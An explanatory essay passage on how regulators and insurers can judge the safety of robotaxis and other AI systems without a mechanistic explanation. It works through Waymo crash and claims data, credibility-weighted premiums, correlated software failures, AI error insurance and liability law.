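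Waymo relied instead on driving with safety drivers, collision-avoidance tests, and simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In the simulations, its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful, but human drivers caused all the original crashes, so the set can't include a failure that only a neural network would produce. Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and crash data afterwards to check that the process works. It did not justify the start with a demonstrated crash rate or, as far as its account shows, with a mechanistic explanation.

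This was defensible because few cars were on the road. The table uses the institute's counts of injury crashes to show how the evidence grew. Human drivers had about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles.

| End of year | Driverless miles since 2021 | Injury crashes | 95 percent upper bound, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.3 million | 0 | 9.1 |
| 2022 | 0.9 million | 0 | 3.5 |
| 2023 | 10.0 million | 6 | 1.2 |
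| 2024 | 50.0 million | 14 | 0.4 |

By this measure, Waymo had no statistical proof that its cars injured fewer people than human drivers until some time in 2023. But if the cars had been three times as dangerous as human drivers, they would have been in about four injury crashes by the end of 2022, with only a 2 percent chance of having none. Those crashes would have revealed the danger before the cars had driven the full 50 million miles, over which they would have caused more than 200 injury crashes.

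A regulator could use the same numbers to decide how large each stage should be:

worst plausible number of crashes in the next stage = upper bound × miles planned

At the start of 2023, the highest plausible rate of injury crashes for Waymo was 3.5 per million miles. At that rate, it would have had 32 injury crashes over the 9.1 million miles it drove that year, compared with about 14 for human drivers. A regulator who found that too many could have allowed 3 million miles first and then recalculated the rate. After a major software update or a move to motorways, the regulator should return the company to a smaller mileage limit.

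Clinics can also limit the harm by restricting what the software may decide. In Sweden it influenced how many radiologists read an examination, but it could not clear a woman on its own. A hospital that wanted to rely on it more could let it clear the lowest-scoring tenth of examinations, with a radiologist checking a random sample of them.

Staged deployment works only if people outside the company can see the results. Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, had 38 driverless crashes in 2023 that Teoh and colleagues judged possibly reportable. That year one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise ended driverless operations in October. Because the company had not published adequate mileage figures, outsiders could not tell whether 38 crashes was high or normal for the distance driven.

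Another problem is that a small fleet may not encounter rare conditions until it has become a large one. Waymo's cars had driven well over 200 million miles on ordinary streets before freeway construction zones caused the recall described earlier. After the cars returned to freeways, they had more incidents in construction zones on Highway 101. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company off the state's freeways, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The regulator could withdraw that stage of deployment without the others because freeways are easy to distinguish from other roads.

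## How an insurer turns a failure rate into a premium

A regulator can refuse to approve a car until the evidence is good enough, but an insurer that wants the business has to name a price. It starts from the pure premium, the expected cost of claims per unit of exposure:

pure premium = claims per million miles × average cost of a claim

An insurer that charged only this would lose money in many years, because claims often cost more than expected. It adds a margin in case its estimate is too low. It also needs capital, which is money that investors set aside to pay claims in a very bad year and on which they expect a return. Expenses such as salaries and commissions take a share of whatever the customer pays, so

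premium = (pure premium + margin for uncertainty + cost of capital) ÷ (1 − expense share)

### From a missed pedestrian to a claim

Neither formula includes the perception system's failure rate. To connect that rate to the formulas, the insurer has to estimate several quantities from different kinds of evidence. The taxi company's safety case supplies the first two.

| Step | Taxi company | Source of the estimate |
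|---|---|---|
| Dangerous misses | 1 per 20,000 hours | Test drives with checked recordings |
| Monitor also fails to brake | 1 in 100 | Track tests, study of shared causes |
| Victim makes a claim against the company | 9 in 10 (assumed) | Insurers' claims files |
| Cost of the claim | Unknown | Settlements and court awards |

At 25 miles per hour, the first three steps give 0.018 claims per million miles. Waymo's injury claims from all causes, described below, came to about 0.08 per million miles. If the taxi company had a similar total, halving the number of pedestrians its detector misses would reduce its injury claims by only about a tenth, because most claims would have other causes.

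Crash counts are closer to what the insurer needs, but they don't convert easily into claims either. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, counted 648 Waymo crashes in NHTSA's reports over about 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million. An earlier study of liability claims found 0.43 claims per million miles, roughly one for every 13 crashes in Jang's count. Most of the gap exists because companies must report crashes regardless of who caused them, while a liability insurer pays only when its own customer is responsible.

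The ratio of injury claims to injury crashes for human drivers would also be misleading if applied to Waymo. Human drivers have about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles in the institute's data and about one injury claim, so roughly two in three crashes lead to a claim. Waymo had 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, so applying the human ratio gives 0.19 claims, more than twice the rate that the claims study found. The counts are small, but a lower ratio is to be expected for cars that other drivers often hit while they are standing still.

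### Two injury claims in 25 million miles

Waymo and Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), conducted the claims study together. It covers 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The comparison with human drivers uses data from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles, according to Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024). The table combines the study's counts with assumed claim costs.

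| | Injury | Property damage |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's claims | 2 | 9 |
| Claims expected from human drivers | 26 | 78 |
| Waymo's claims per million miles | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 95 percent range | 0.01 to 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.68 |
| Human claims per million miles | 1.03 | 3.08 |
| Cost of a claim (assumed) | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Waymo's pure premium per million miles | $7,900 | $3,600 |
| Human pure premium per million miles | $103,000 | $31,000 |

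The ranges are confidence bounds with a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end. Even the top of the injury range is less than a third of the human rate, but it is 30 times the bottom of the range. The pure premium for injuries could therefore be anywhere from $1,000 to $29,000 per million miles, before the insurer accounts for uncertainty in the cost of a claim.

That doubt is large, partly because both injury claims were still open when Waymo published the results, so the study could not show the final cost of an injury claim against a robotaxi. Rare deaths also account for most of the average cost. The taxi company's safety case allows one pedestrian death per 20 million hours, or 500 million miles. If a death costs $5 million, such deaths add $10,000 per million miles, more than doubling the $7,900 in the table. A fleet could go years without such a claim, and an insurer relying on that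 record would underestimate the pure premium by more than half.

### How much weight to give the record

Suppose this record belonged to the taxi company, and an insurer had to set next year's price. It could trust the two claims, charge the human rate, or choose something in between. Actuaries, the people who calculate insurance prices, have worked on this problem for more than a century under the name of credibility theory. The usual formula is

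rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × comparison rate

where Z, the credibility, is a weight between 0 and 1. The word does not refer to honesty. As Atkinson (2019), in *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions*, explains, data with low credibility may be perfectly accurate but receive less than full weight in the average.

The classical method gives a record full weight once it contains 1,082 claims. If claims are independent, the standard deviation of their number is the square root of the expected number, which for 1,082 is about 33. A count then has a 90 percent chance of falling within 1.645 standard deviations of its expected value, or 54 claims, and 54 is 5 percent of 1,082. For a smaller number of claims, n, the weight is

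Z = √(n ÷ 1,082)

With the 26 claims expected from human drivers, Z is 16 percent and the estimated rate is 0.88 per million miles. OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a textbook chapter, defines the standard by expected claims but notes that actuaries usually have to use observed claims. With the two observed claims, Z falls to 4 percent and the rate rises to 0.99. Using observed claims therefore gives a safer car's record less weight, and a car that never caused a claim would always be charged the human rate.

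The second method, the gamma-Poisson model, treats the true rate as uncertain and updates it with the record. The actuary's starting belief takes the form of a gamma distribution, a curve over all positive rates. It works like the imaginary driving records in Popov's calculation. A weak belief centred on the human rate is worth one claim in 0.97 million miles, and adding the real record gives

(1 + 2) ÷ (0.97 + 25.3) = 0.11 claims per million miles

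The company's 1,000 taxis drive about 182 million miles a year. At $100,000 per injury claim, the fleet's expected claim costs differ about eightfold depending on the method.

| Method | Weight on own record | Claims per million miles | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate only | 0 | 1.03 | $18.8 million |
| Classical, 2 observed claims | 4 percent | 0.99 | $18.0 million |
| Classical, 26 expected claims | 16 percent | 0.88 | $16.1 million |
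| Gamma-Poisson, weak prior | 96 percent | 0.11 | $2.1 million |
| Own record only | 100 percent | 0.08 | $1.4 million |

They differ because they answer different questions. The classical method tests whether the record is long enough to measure the company's own rate to within 5 percent. Two claims are far too few for that, so the method gives most of the weight to the comparison rate, which it assumes is relevant and exactly known. It never checks whether the record contradicts that rate. This record contradicts it very strongly, since drivers with an expected 26 claims would have two or fewer about twice in a billion tries.

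The gamma-Poisson model gives the classical answer only if the starting belief carries as much weight as data showing about 142 claims in 138 million miles. Before seeing any robotaxi claims, an actuary with that belief would have been 95 percent sure that the cars' claim rate was within about 16 percent of the human rate, and nobody had grounds to be that sure about a new kind of driver.

The classical method works well for its original purpose, which is to keep a customer's premium from swinging every year when the customer closely resembles others in its class. According to Atkinson, one weakness is that results may be distorted when a new type of cover has no appropriate comparison rate. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury claims than the newest human-driven cars, which implies about 20 expected claims instead of 26. With those cars as the comparison, the classical estimate drops from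 0.88 to 0.69, while the gamma-Poisson estimate stays at 0.11.

Neither answer is a price yet. The 1,082-claim standard assumes every claim costs the same, and OpenActTexts gives a correction for claims that don't. If the standard deviation of claim costs is three times the average, full weight requires ten times as many claims, and the taxi company's record would get 5 percent weight instead of 16. The gamma-Poisson answer depends on the strength of the starting belief. With ten imaginary claims at the human rate instead of one, the estimate triples to 0.34. The gamma-Poisson method also assumes a constant rate and independent claims, and there is reason to doubt both for software.

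### A city without a record

Jang points out that the usual methods assume a risk that changes slowly, as a population of drivers does, whereas each software release can change a robotaxi's risk overnight. Using reported crashes rather than claims, Jang applied a third method, Bühlmann-Straub credibility, to Waymo's four cities. Its weight is

Z = m ÷ (m + K)

where m is the number of miles and K compares how much the results vary within a city with how much the cities really differ. Phoenix, with 134 crashes in 47 million miles, got a weight of 46 percent, and Austin, with 74 crashes in 7 million, got 12 percent.

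Those weights are surprisingly low. If crashes in each city had been independent and the rate constant, Phoenix's record would have received a weight of well over 90 percent. Jang instead measured how much the crash rate varied between software versions and quarters, and found much more variation than chance alone would produce. Some of it may be an artefact, because Waymo does not publish mileage by software version. The rest is a sign that a robotaxi's past crashes predict its future ones less well than we would expect from the number of crashes.

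Jang's model estimates crash rates for cities where the cars have not yet driven by using data from cities where they have, giving more weight to those with similar streets, population and crash history. Its 95 percent ranges are 0.20 to 3.9 reported crashes per million miles for Denver, 0.14 to 8.3 for Boston and 0.045 to 11.3 for Miami. The central estimates are all near 1, although none of the four cities with driving data had a rate below 2.9. The predictions seem to leave out the effect of the software version that nearly all the cars ran, so an insurer should not use them without correction.

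When the top of the range is 250 times the bottom, an insurer has to charge for a rate near the top, or insure a few cars and revise the price quickly. In Jang's example, a first million miles in Miami without a crash lowers the central estimate from 0.68 to 0.30, and three crashes in that distance raise it to 2.1. Adjusting the price this closely to the record is feasible for a fleet that drives a million miles in two days.

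### One update, many claims

Car insurers rely on claims being nearly independent. One customer's fatigue or bad eyesight has no effect on the next customer's driving, so with enough customers, unexpectedly high and low claims cancel out. Cars that run the same software share its faults, so their claims can be less independent. Seven Waymo cars entered construction zones on a single day in May 2026.

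Suppose the taxi company expects 20 injury claims a year, each costing $100,000, and the insurer must hold enough money to pay every claim in 199 years out of 200. In the first scenario, the claims are independent. In the second, the company has an average of 19 ordinary claims a year, plus a 1 in 100 chance each year that a faulty update injures 100 people before the company withdraws it. That adds an average of one claim a year, so the expected total is still 20. The table is based on a capital cost of 10 percent a year and expenses of 20 percent of the premium. The margin for uncertainty is half a standard deviation of the gamma-Poisson estimate.

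| | Independent claims | Occasional faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | 20 | 20 |
| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | 32 | 119 |
| Expected cost | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Margin for uncertainty | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Capital beyond the expected cost | $1.2 million | $9.9 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $0.12 million | $0.99 million |
| Premium | $3.4 million | $4.5 million |

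The two fleets have the same average failure rate, but the insurer needs eight times as much capital for the second, which pays a third more in premiums. Insuring more companies may not reduce the capital needed for each one. If ten such companies use unrelated software and have independent claims, the insurer needs less than $400,000 of capital for each instead of $1.2 million. If all ten buy the same software and can suffer the same faulty update, it still needs $9.9 million for each.

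An error in the estimated failure rate also affects every car in the fleet. If the insurer assumes a rate of 0.11 and the true rate is 0.27, it charges too little for each car, and insuring more of them increases the loss.

The chance of a faulty update is also very hard to estimate. If it is 1 in 300 a year instead of 1 in 100, it falls outside the 1-in-200 standard, and the required capital drops to about $1.4 million. By the rule of three, showing that such events occur less than once in 300 years would take 900 years without one. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which covers AI sold as an online service, says there is no loss history for calculating this kind of risk and proposes using cloud outages and faulty software releases as analogies. For robotaxis, the recalls described earlier are a closer analogy, but they caused few injuries and so don't show how costly a bad one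 could be.

Several companies may also build on one supplier's model. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) observes that a fault in such a model can affect every business using it at once, without an outside trigger such as a storm. A white paper from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re makes a similar point and adds that natural disasters have clearer limits in place and time, according to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

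Different models can share faults too. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), a study by employees of the reinsurer Munich Re and the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, found substantial correlations between models' errors, especially when the models shared algorithms, training data or an underlying model. This agrees with what Gottschalk and colleagues found for image networks. An insurer therefore can't assume that two robotaxi customers' claims are independent just because the customers have different suppliers.

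*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI agents, judges that the risk of such linked losses is currently low or can be managed by excluding them from cover, but expects this to change quickly. The risk is already higher for a robotaxi fleet, because thousands of cars on public roads run one company's software.

### Cover against a rising error rate

Some insurers cover the model's errors directly. Munich Re launched the first such policy, aiSure, at the end of 2018, but few customers bought it at first (Banham, 2022). It pays when a model does worse than a threshold agreed in advance, even if nobody is hurt or sues. In 2026 the Bermudian insurer Mosaic began offering up to €15 million of this cover in partnership with aiSure. According to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, the threshold is set separately for each customer, for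 example for a quality-control system promised to detect 95 percent of defects.

Suppose such a system inspects parts that include 10,000 defective ones a year, and the insurer pays $1,000 for every missed defect beyond the permitted 500. If the system's true miss rate is 4 percent, it will miss about 400, with a standard deviation of 20. The chance of it missing more than 500 by luck alone is less than one in a million, so the cover costs the insurer almost nothing as long as the miss rate stays at 4 percent.

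Threshold cover is mostly insurance against distribution shift, because it pays out when the miss rate rises. If there is a 1 in 20 chance each year that a new material or an ageing camera raises the miss rate to 8 percent, and the insurer would owe $300,000 in such a year, the pure premium is $15,000. The manufacturer bears the cost of the ordinary 400 misses. *Insuring AI*, a set of slides by Prosiegel, a Munich Re underwriter, describes the product as insuring errors above expectation. It names changes in the inputs and changes in the right answer for a given input as the main concerns.

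To set a price, Munich Re first reviews how the customer built, monitors and updates the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses the model's past performance to estimate how likely the model is to do worse than promised, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Prosiegel's slides also include stress tests and checks on how the results vary over time and between subsets of the data. The insurer needs records that compare past predictions with what turned out to be true.

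Munich Re calls this approach "model-agnostic" and bases the premium on the model's quality and the stability of its performance. It does not list a mechanistic explanation among its requirements. So in at least one market, a measured error rate and a review of the process behind it have been enough for an insurer to risk its own money.

That market differs considerably from pedestrian detection. Munich Re's *aiSure* page recommends the cover for frequent errors that each cost little, whereas missed pedestrians are rare and expensive. A threshold also works only if someone discovers the errors. A factory learns of a missed defect when the customer returns the part, but many of a pedestrian detector's misses go unrecorded. Breast-screening software fits better because many missed cancers are discovered within a few years. By then, however, the insurer may have sold several more years of cover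 at the wrong price.

Another Munich Re product uses human performance as the threshold. In the example on Munich Re's *aiSelf* page, a bank replaces its property valuers with a model, and the insurer pays for mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. A similar policy for robotaxis would need someone to decide what a competent driver would have done in each crash.

### When an explanation would lower the price

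Knowing how the detector works would hardly change the estimate for cars that keep the same software in the same city. After 25 million miles, the gamma-Poisson model already puts 96 percent of the weight on the claims record, and the claims count includes the effects of every mechanism, whether or not anyone understands it.

After an update, the insurer must decide how much of the old record still applies. If it counts only a tenth of the old miles and claims, the estimated rate rises from 0.11 to 0.34, and the expected yearly cost rises from $2.1 million to $6.3 million. If engineers could show that the update had not changed anything the detector uses to recognise people, the insurer would have a reason to keep the full record, which could save the company up to $4 million a year. The insurer should not accept such a claim too easily, because Waymo's school-bus fault began as a side effect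 of an update.

The other possible saving is in capital. If an inspection of the network's internal features caught 80 percent of faulty updates before release, the yearly chance of the 100-injury event would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500, and the premium in the example would fall by about $1.2 million. An inspection that caught only 10 percent would save almost nothing, because the yearly chance would still be above 1 in 200. The insurer has no measured catch rate on which to base a discount, either for this saving or for the test mileage that an inspection might replace.

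The company can get most of the same reduction more cheaply, and without explaining the network, by installing each update in a tenth of its cars first. If a fault appears there and injures 10 people instead of 100, the capital needed is about $1.3 million, close to the figure for independent claims. This works for faults that appear within days. An update that the company tries out in June and installs everywhere in July could still contain a fault that appears only in November fog, and an inspection able to find that fault would be worth paying for.

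## Whether insurance can stand in for certification

Insurance might be an alternative to certification, because a premium that falls when a fleet becomes safer gives the operator a reason to improve it. A law could make developers pay for the harm their driving systems cause and require them to insure against it. Nobody would have to approve a car's pedestrian detector or explain how it works. If insurers thought the detector was dangerous, they would charge so much that the taxi company couldn't run its cars at a profit.

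In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil made a related proposal for AI in general. He favours compulsory insurance and strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was not careless.

Insurance has some attractions as a substitute for certification. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk and customers if it overestimates it, whereas a regulator bears neither loss. An insurer can also change its price as soon as new data arrive. Insurers don't need a theory of how a model works, as Munich Re's cover for model errors shows.

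A new company has no claims record, but its insurer could ask for a safety case, as a regulator would. American fire insurers did something similar in the 1890s, when they backed a laboratory that tested electrical goods. It grew into UL, which publishes the UL 4600 standard for self-driving cars. In that case, insurance led to private certification instead of replacing certification.

### Half price for a Tesla that drives itself

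In January 2026, the American insurer Lemonade began charging Tesla owners about half price for each mile driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Despite the name, drivers must watch the road and be ready to take over. The car reports which miles the software drove.

The published evidence for the discount is thin. Lemonade tells customers that Tesla reports 52 percent fewer crashes with the software, with 14 percent fewer on highways and 63 percent fewer elsewhere. Lemonade's co-founder, Shai Wininger, said the company also uses its own insurance data, but gave no details of what Tesla had supplied, according to ProgramBusiness' *Lemonade Announces Rate Cuts for Tesla Drivers Using Full Self-Driving Software* (2026). When an analyst asked in July what the company had learned about the frequency and cost of claims, the chief financial officer, Tim Bixby, replied that it was "awfully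 early" and that Lemonade had released no real data, according to a transcript of the investor call (Lemonade, 2026). He added that the trends were positive and that the 50 percent figure came from Lemonade's own analysis.

Tesla's figures don't support the same discount on every road. Suppose claims cost Lemonade 10 cents a mile when a person drives on the highway. If the software reduced crashes by 14 percent and the average cost of a crash stayed the same, claims would fall to 8.6 cents a mile, but Lemonade would still halve the price. Drivers also choose when to use the software, and if they mostly use it on easy roads or in good weather, some of the reported reduction in crashes comes from those conditions. And because a person is always supervising, the discount reflects the safety of driver and software together, which may be very different from the safety of the software alone.

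Tesla's own insurance business, which presumably has at least as much data as Lemonade, offers a smaller discount. It takes up to 10 percent off the monthly premium of drivers who use the software for more than half their miles. Lemonade would take about 30 percent off for a driver who used it for 60 percent of their miles, if the whole premium depended on mileage.

A discount can also help win customers. Phillips (2026), in *Why One Insurer Is Charging Half Price for Every Mile*, reports that Lemonade's product for self-driving Teslas converts about 70 percent more potential customers than its comparable ordinary cover. Lemonade's chief executive, Daniel Schreiber, told investors that the company can accept lower margins on car insurance to gain market share because it spends less than its rivals on handling claims.

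There is no evidence that Lemonade set the Tesla discount below cost. But if it undercharged 10,000 drivers by $200 a year each, it would lose $2 million a year, about 3 percent of the $64 million it spent on growth in the second quarter of 2026 alone. An insurer that wants to grow can tolerate an error of that size for years, so the threat of losses is a weaker check on its prices than the proposal assumes.

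### What other insurers want first

The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), whose members sell about half of US car insurance, is much more cautious. It thinks insurers need credible data on the frequency and severity of claims, on causation and on repair costs before they can price automated miles differently, according to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*. The IIHS finding that Waymo's cars crash 68 percent less often than human drivers provides only part of that data, because it counts crashes instead of claims and covers one company.

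Premiums reflect repair costs as well as safety. In a NAMIC analysis, *Autonomous Vehicle Technology and the Insurance Impact*, Odom (2025) cites an estimate that the industry's total repair costs have risen 96 percent since 2009, and attributes the rise to new vehicle technology. If a car crashes half as often but costs twice as much to repair, covering damage to the car itself costs the same as before. A regulator using premiums to measure safety would therefore have to look only at the part that covers harm to other people.

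NAMIC also does not want premiums to replace safety checks. Its *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026), submitted to a US Senate committee, opposes releasing automated vehicles "without proven validation of safety". NAMIC wants the federal government to set minimum safety standards and supports a bill that would make companies report their mileage, injuries and unplanned stoppages. According to the statement, insurers campaigned for seat-belt laws nearly forty years ago, when fewer than 15 percent of drivers wore belts. A discount for wearing a belt would have been hard to enforce because insurers can't easily see who wears one.

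The United States is already fairly close to the proposal. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency has to approve a driving system before its release. The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, objected that a draft bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would allow commercial deployment without even a minimal federal safety evaluation. NAMIC fears that the same draft could override state rules on licensing and insurance. However, Stillman (2026), in *US Aims to Set Guardrails for Autonomous Vehicle Behavior*, reports that the government is developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

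### Robot policies and AI exclusions

Some insurers are selling cover for driverless cars and robots without waiting for more data. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) lists several products:

- Allianz Partners is to provide Waymo with fleet and product liability insurance for its launches in London and Munich.
- Tokio Marine planned to start selling cover for AI robots in November, at premiums about 20 percent above those for conventional industrial cover. It pays for repairs and injuries to other people, and for replacement workers or rented robots.
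- CPIC, a Chinese insurer, covers humanoid robots by the day, week or month.

Short policies suit a risk with little history because the insurer can change the price or stop selling before it has lost much. Tokio Marine's policy also pays for replacements, so its higher premium doesn't show that the company considers AI robots more dangerous than other machines.

Other insurers are excluding AI from their policies. In July 2026 the trade site Claims Journal reported growing interest in such exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, had issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January. They target models that produce text, images and other content, so they should not affect a robotaxi's motor policy. But a supplier of driving software that also uses generative models could have part of its business uninsured.

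An insurer might exclude a risk because it expects heavy losses, or only because it can't estimate them. If insurance replaced certification, either kind of exclusion would keep a system off the road. A safe detector from a new company could then fail to reach the market because no insurer had enough data, and the company would have no regulator to appeal to. In *Insuring Autonomy* (2026), the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), another trade group, says it wants insurers to remain free to decline a risk. That is reasonable for a business, but hard to combine with a law that forbids anyone to operate without cover.

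### Companies that cannot pay

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court awards. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a company has too little reason to take care and too much reason to engage in risky activities, because other people bear part of the loss.

Suppose a small robotaxi company has $5 million in assets. Each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that a faulty update injures 100 people, causing $100,000 of harm to each. The company could try every update in a tenth of its cars first, which would reduce the injuries to 10 but cost $70,000 a year in delays. This is worth doing because it reduces the expected harm by $90,000 a year, from $100,000 to $10,000. The table shows how much of that $90,000 the company itself would save.

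| Insurance | Company's expected saving per year |
|---|---|
| None | $40,000 |
| $1 million of cover | $50,000 |
| $10 million of cover, and the insurer checks how the company releases updates | $90,000 |
| $10 million of cover, and the insurer can't check | $0 |

The precaution saves the company more than its $70,000 cost only in the third case. Without insurance, the company can lose at most its $5 million, so the victims bear half of the worst loss. With $1 million of cover, the insurer pays the same amount whether 10 or 100 people are hurt, so the premium doesn't fall when the company takes the precaution. Full cover from an insurer that can't observe the precaution is worse for safety than no insurance, because the company pays the same premium whether or not it takes the precaution. Shavell later found that compulsory insurance can likewise reduce care if insurers can't observe how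 careful their customers are.

An insurer can easily check whether a company releases updates in stages, but it would have much more trouble checking whether an inspection of the network's internal features had removed a dangerous fault. A company that paid for such an inspection might therefore get no discount even if its cars became safer.

### How much cover the law requires

The obvious reply is to require enough cover, but most existing American laws don't. *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (Smith, 2026) counts 38 states with liability cover rules for operating or testing automated vehicles. Nineteen of them require the same cover as for ordinary cars, and none sets a minimum above $10 million. The table compares some of the minimums with the $5 million cost of a death used in the premium example.

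| State | Minimum cover | Share of a $5 million claim |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | $25,000 per injured person | 0.5 percent |
| Alabama, private vehicles | $100,000 | 2 percent |
| Arkansas | $750,000 | 15 percent |
| Florida, on-demand services | $1 million | 20 percent |
| California | $5 million | 100 percent |

The low minimums matter mainly for small companies, which may have the least evidence that their cars are safe. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, could pay far larger claims. In Arizona, an insurer that sold a small company only the legal minimum would have little financial reason to care whether the company's detector killed people, because a death would cost the insurer $25,000.

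Many states also let companies set aside their own money or post a bond instead of buying a policy. A rich company can then meet the requirement without any insurer estimating its risk. It still has a strong reason to be careful, since it would pay the claims itself, but the public and regulators have no premium to look at.

Raising the minimum has limits, because no insurer will promise to pay for every conceivable loss. Weil proposes letting courts award punitive damages in smaller accidents that came close to being uninsurable disasters. If a faulty update injured one person but could easily have injured thousands, the company would pay for some of that larger risk while it still had the money. But a court would have to estimate how likely the larger accident was, which is as hard as the estimate a certifier would have made beforehand.

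### Harm that leads to no claim

Premiums reflect only harm that leads to a claim. When Waymo recalled its cars for passing stopped school buses, it knew of no resulting collisions, so a liability insurer would have had nothing to pay and no reason to raise the premium. Robotaxis that block a fire engine may also cause harm that nobody can trace to them.

In medicine the gap is larger. Localio and colleagues (1991) compared hospital records with malpractice claims in New York and estimated that fewer than 2 percent of negligent injuries led to a claim. The figure is old, but patients still often can't tell when something went wrong. A woman whose cancer the screening software missed may never learn that it was visible on the earlier scan. If one harmful miss in 50 leads to a claim, preventing 50 of them spares the insurer only about one claim.

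Supporters could reply that a law can make companies pay for more events, through fixed penalties for illegal passes or compulsory reviews of earlier scans when a patient develops cancer. These measures would help, but someone would have to decide which events count and then look for them, which is much of what a regulator already does.

### An affordable risk

Even if every victim claimed and every company could pay, premiums might not keep a dangerous fleet off the road. At the claim costs assumed earlier, human drivers cause about $134,000 of injury and property claims per million miles, or 13 cents a mile. A taxi driver who earns $20 an hour and averages 25 miles per hour costs 80 cents a mile. A robotaxi that eliminated the wage could cause almost seven times as many claims as a human driver and still cost no more to run than a taxi with a driver. Sensors, remote staff and the insurer's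 margins would lower that multiple, but a fleet several times as dangerous as human drivers could remain profitable.

The calculation depends on the damages courts award. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million when it assesses new rules, well above the $5 million assumed here. If damages were that high, dangerous fleets would be less profitable. Damages also depend partly on lost earnings, so a company pays less when its system fails to detect a retired person than when it fails to detect a commuter.

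An average premium can hide a risk to a small group. Suppose one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, and the detector misses wheelchair users ten times as often as other people. This raises the total number of misses by only 1.8 percent, so the premium would hardly change. A company could rationally leave the fault unrepaired if the repair cost more than the claims. Koopman's requirement that no identifiable group face substantially more risk would keep that car off the road.

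Economists who favour liability can answer that every safety rule accepts some deaths, and that a price at least makes the trade-off explicit. That is true, and a regulator who delays a safer car also causes deaths. But the insurer and the company agree on the premium without consulting the pedestrians who bear the risk. Those pedestrians may reasonably reject the risk even if somebody can afford to compensate their families.

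### Paying first and recovering later

British law deals with one weakness of liability, the time and expense of proving who was at fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself must compensate the victim, who doesn't have to prove that the detector was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

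Britain requires prior approval as well as insurance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle needs government authorisation and must be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Authorisation is meant to prevent unsafe cars from hurting people, while compulsory insurance ensures that victims receive money.

The developer pays for a crash only if the insurer recovers the money from it. Suppose an expert analysis of a crash costs $50,000 and the claim is for $10,000 of property damage. The insurer will probably pay the claim without investigating and spread the cost over its customers' premiums. If 20 claims seem to involve the same fault, the insurer has $200,000 to recover and a reason to investigate. Rare faults that cause small losses may therefore never cost the developer anything.

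APCIA presents the British approach as one of several options for the United States. It thinks state liability law can adapt if insurers have reasonable access to data, and it opposes both immunity and strict liability for manufacturers. Its opposition to strict liability is a further difficulty for the proposal, which relies on developers being liable without proof of fault.

### Settling fault without opening the network

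Suppose the taxi company's car hits a man. His lawyer first has to show that the car was driving itself, and can use a log to do so. APCIA wants automated systems to record their operating data, which would serve like a driver's recollection, and wants companies to make crash data, images and video available on reasonable terms. Odom warns that older crash recorders produced code that owners could not read and experts could misinterpret, so the law also needs to settle the format of the data and who may see it. Allchorne (2026), in *What data will insurers need to handle automated vehicle claims?*, advises British insurers to request only a core set of data if possible.

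A core set of data may be enough for an insurer to pay the victim but not to recover the money from the detector's supplier. If the supplier denies responsibility, the insurer will also want the camera images. They might show that the man was in plain view for three seconds, while the log shows that the detector never reported him. A court could compare the car's behavior with what a careful driver would have done, and find the car at fault without knowing what the network computed. An American motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, took a similar approach in 2018 when he alleged that a Cruise test car had itself driven negligently. General Motors settled the case, so no court decided whether the comparison was fair.

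The supplier may reply that the real cause was a smear on the lens, which the taxi company should have cleaned. Experts could test this by removing the smear from the recorded images and rerunning the same version of the detector. If the detector still misses the man, they could change the colour of his coat in the images. Such tests require access to the exact software and images, but not a mechanistic explanation.

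An explanation is more useful when the dispute is about what the supplier should have known. If the supplier's engineers had inspected the detector before release and found that it depended on orange cloth, their records would be strong evidence against the supplier. This gives suppliers a reason not to inspect, since a supplier that never looked would have no such records. A court could remove that incentive by treating the failure to make a reasonable inspection as negligence. It would then have to decide which inspections are reasonable, and current methods are not reliable enough to make that easy.
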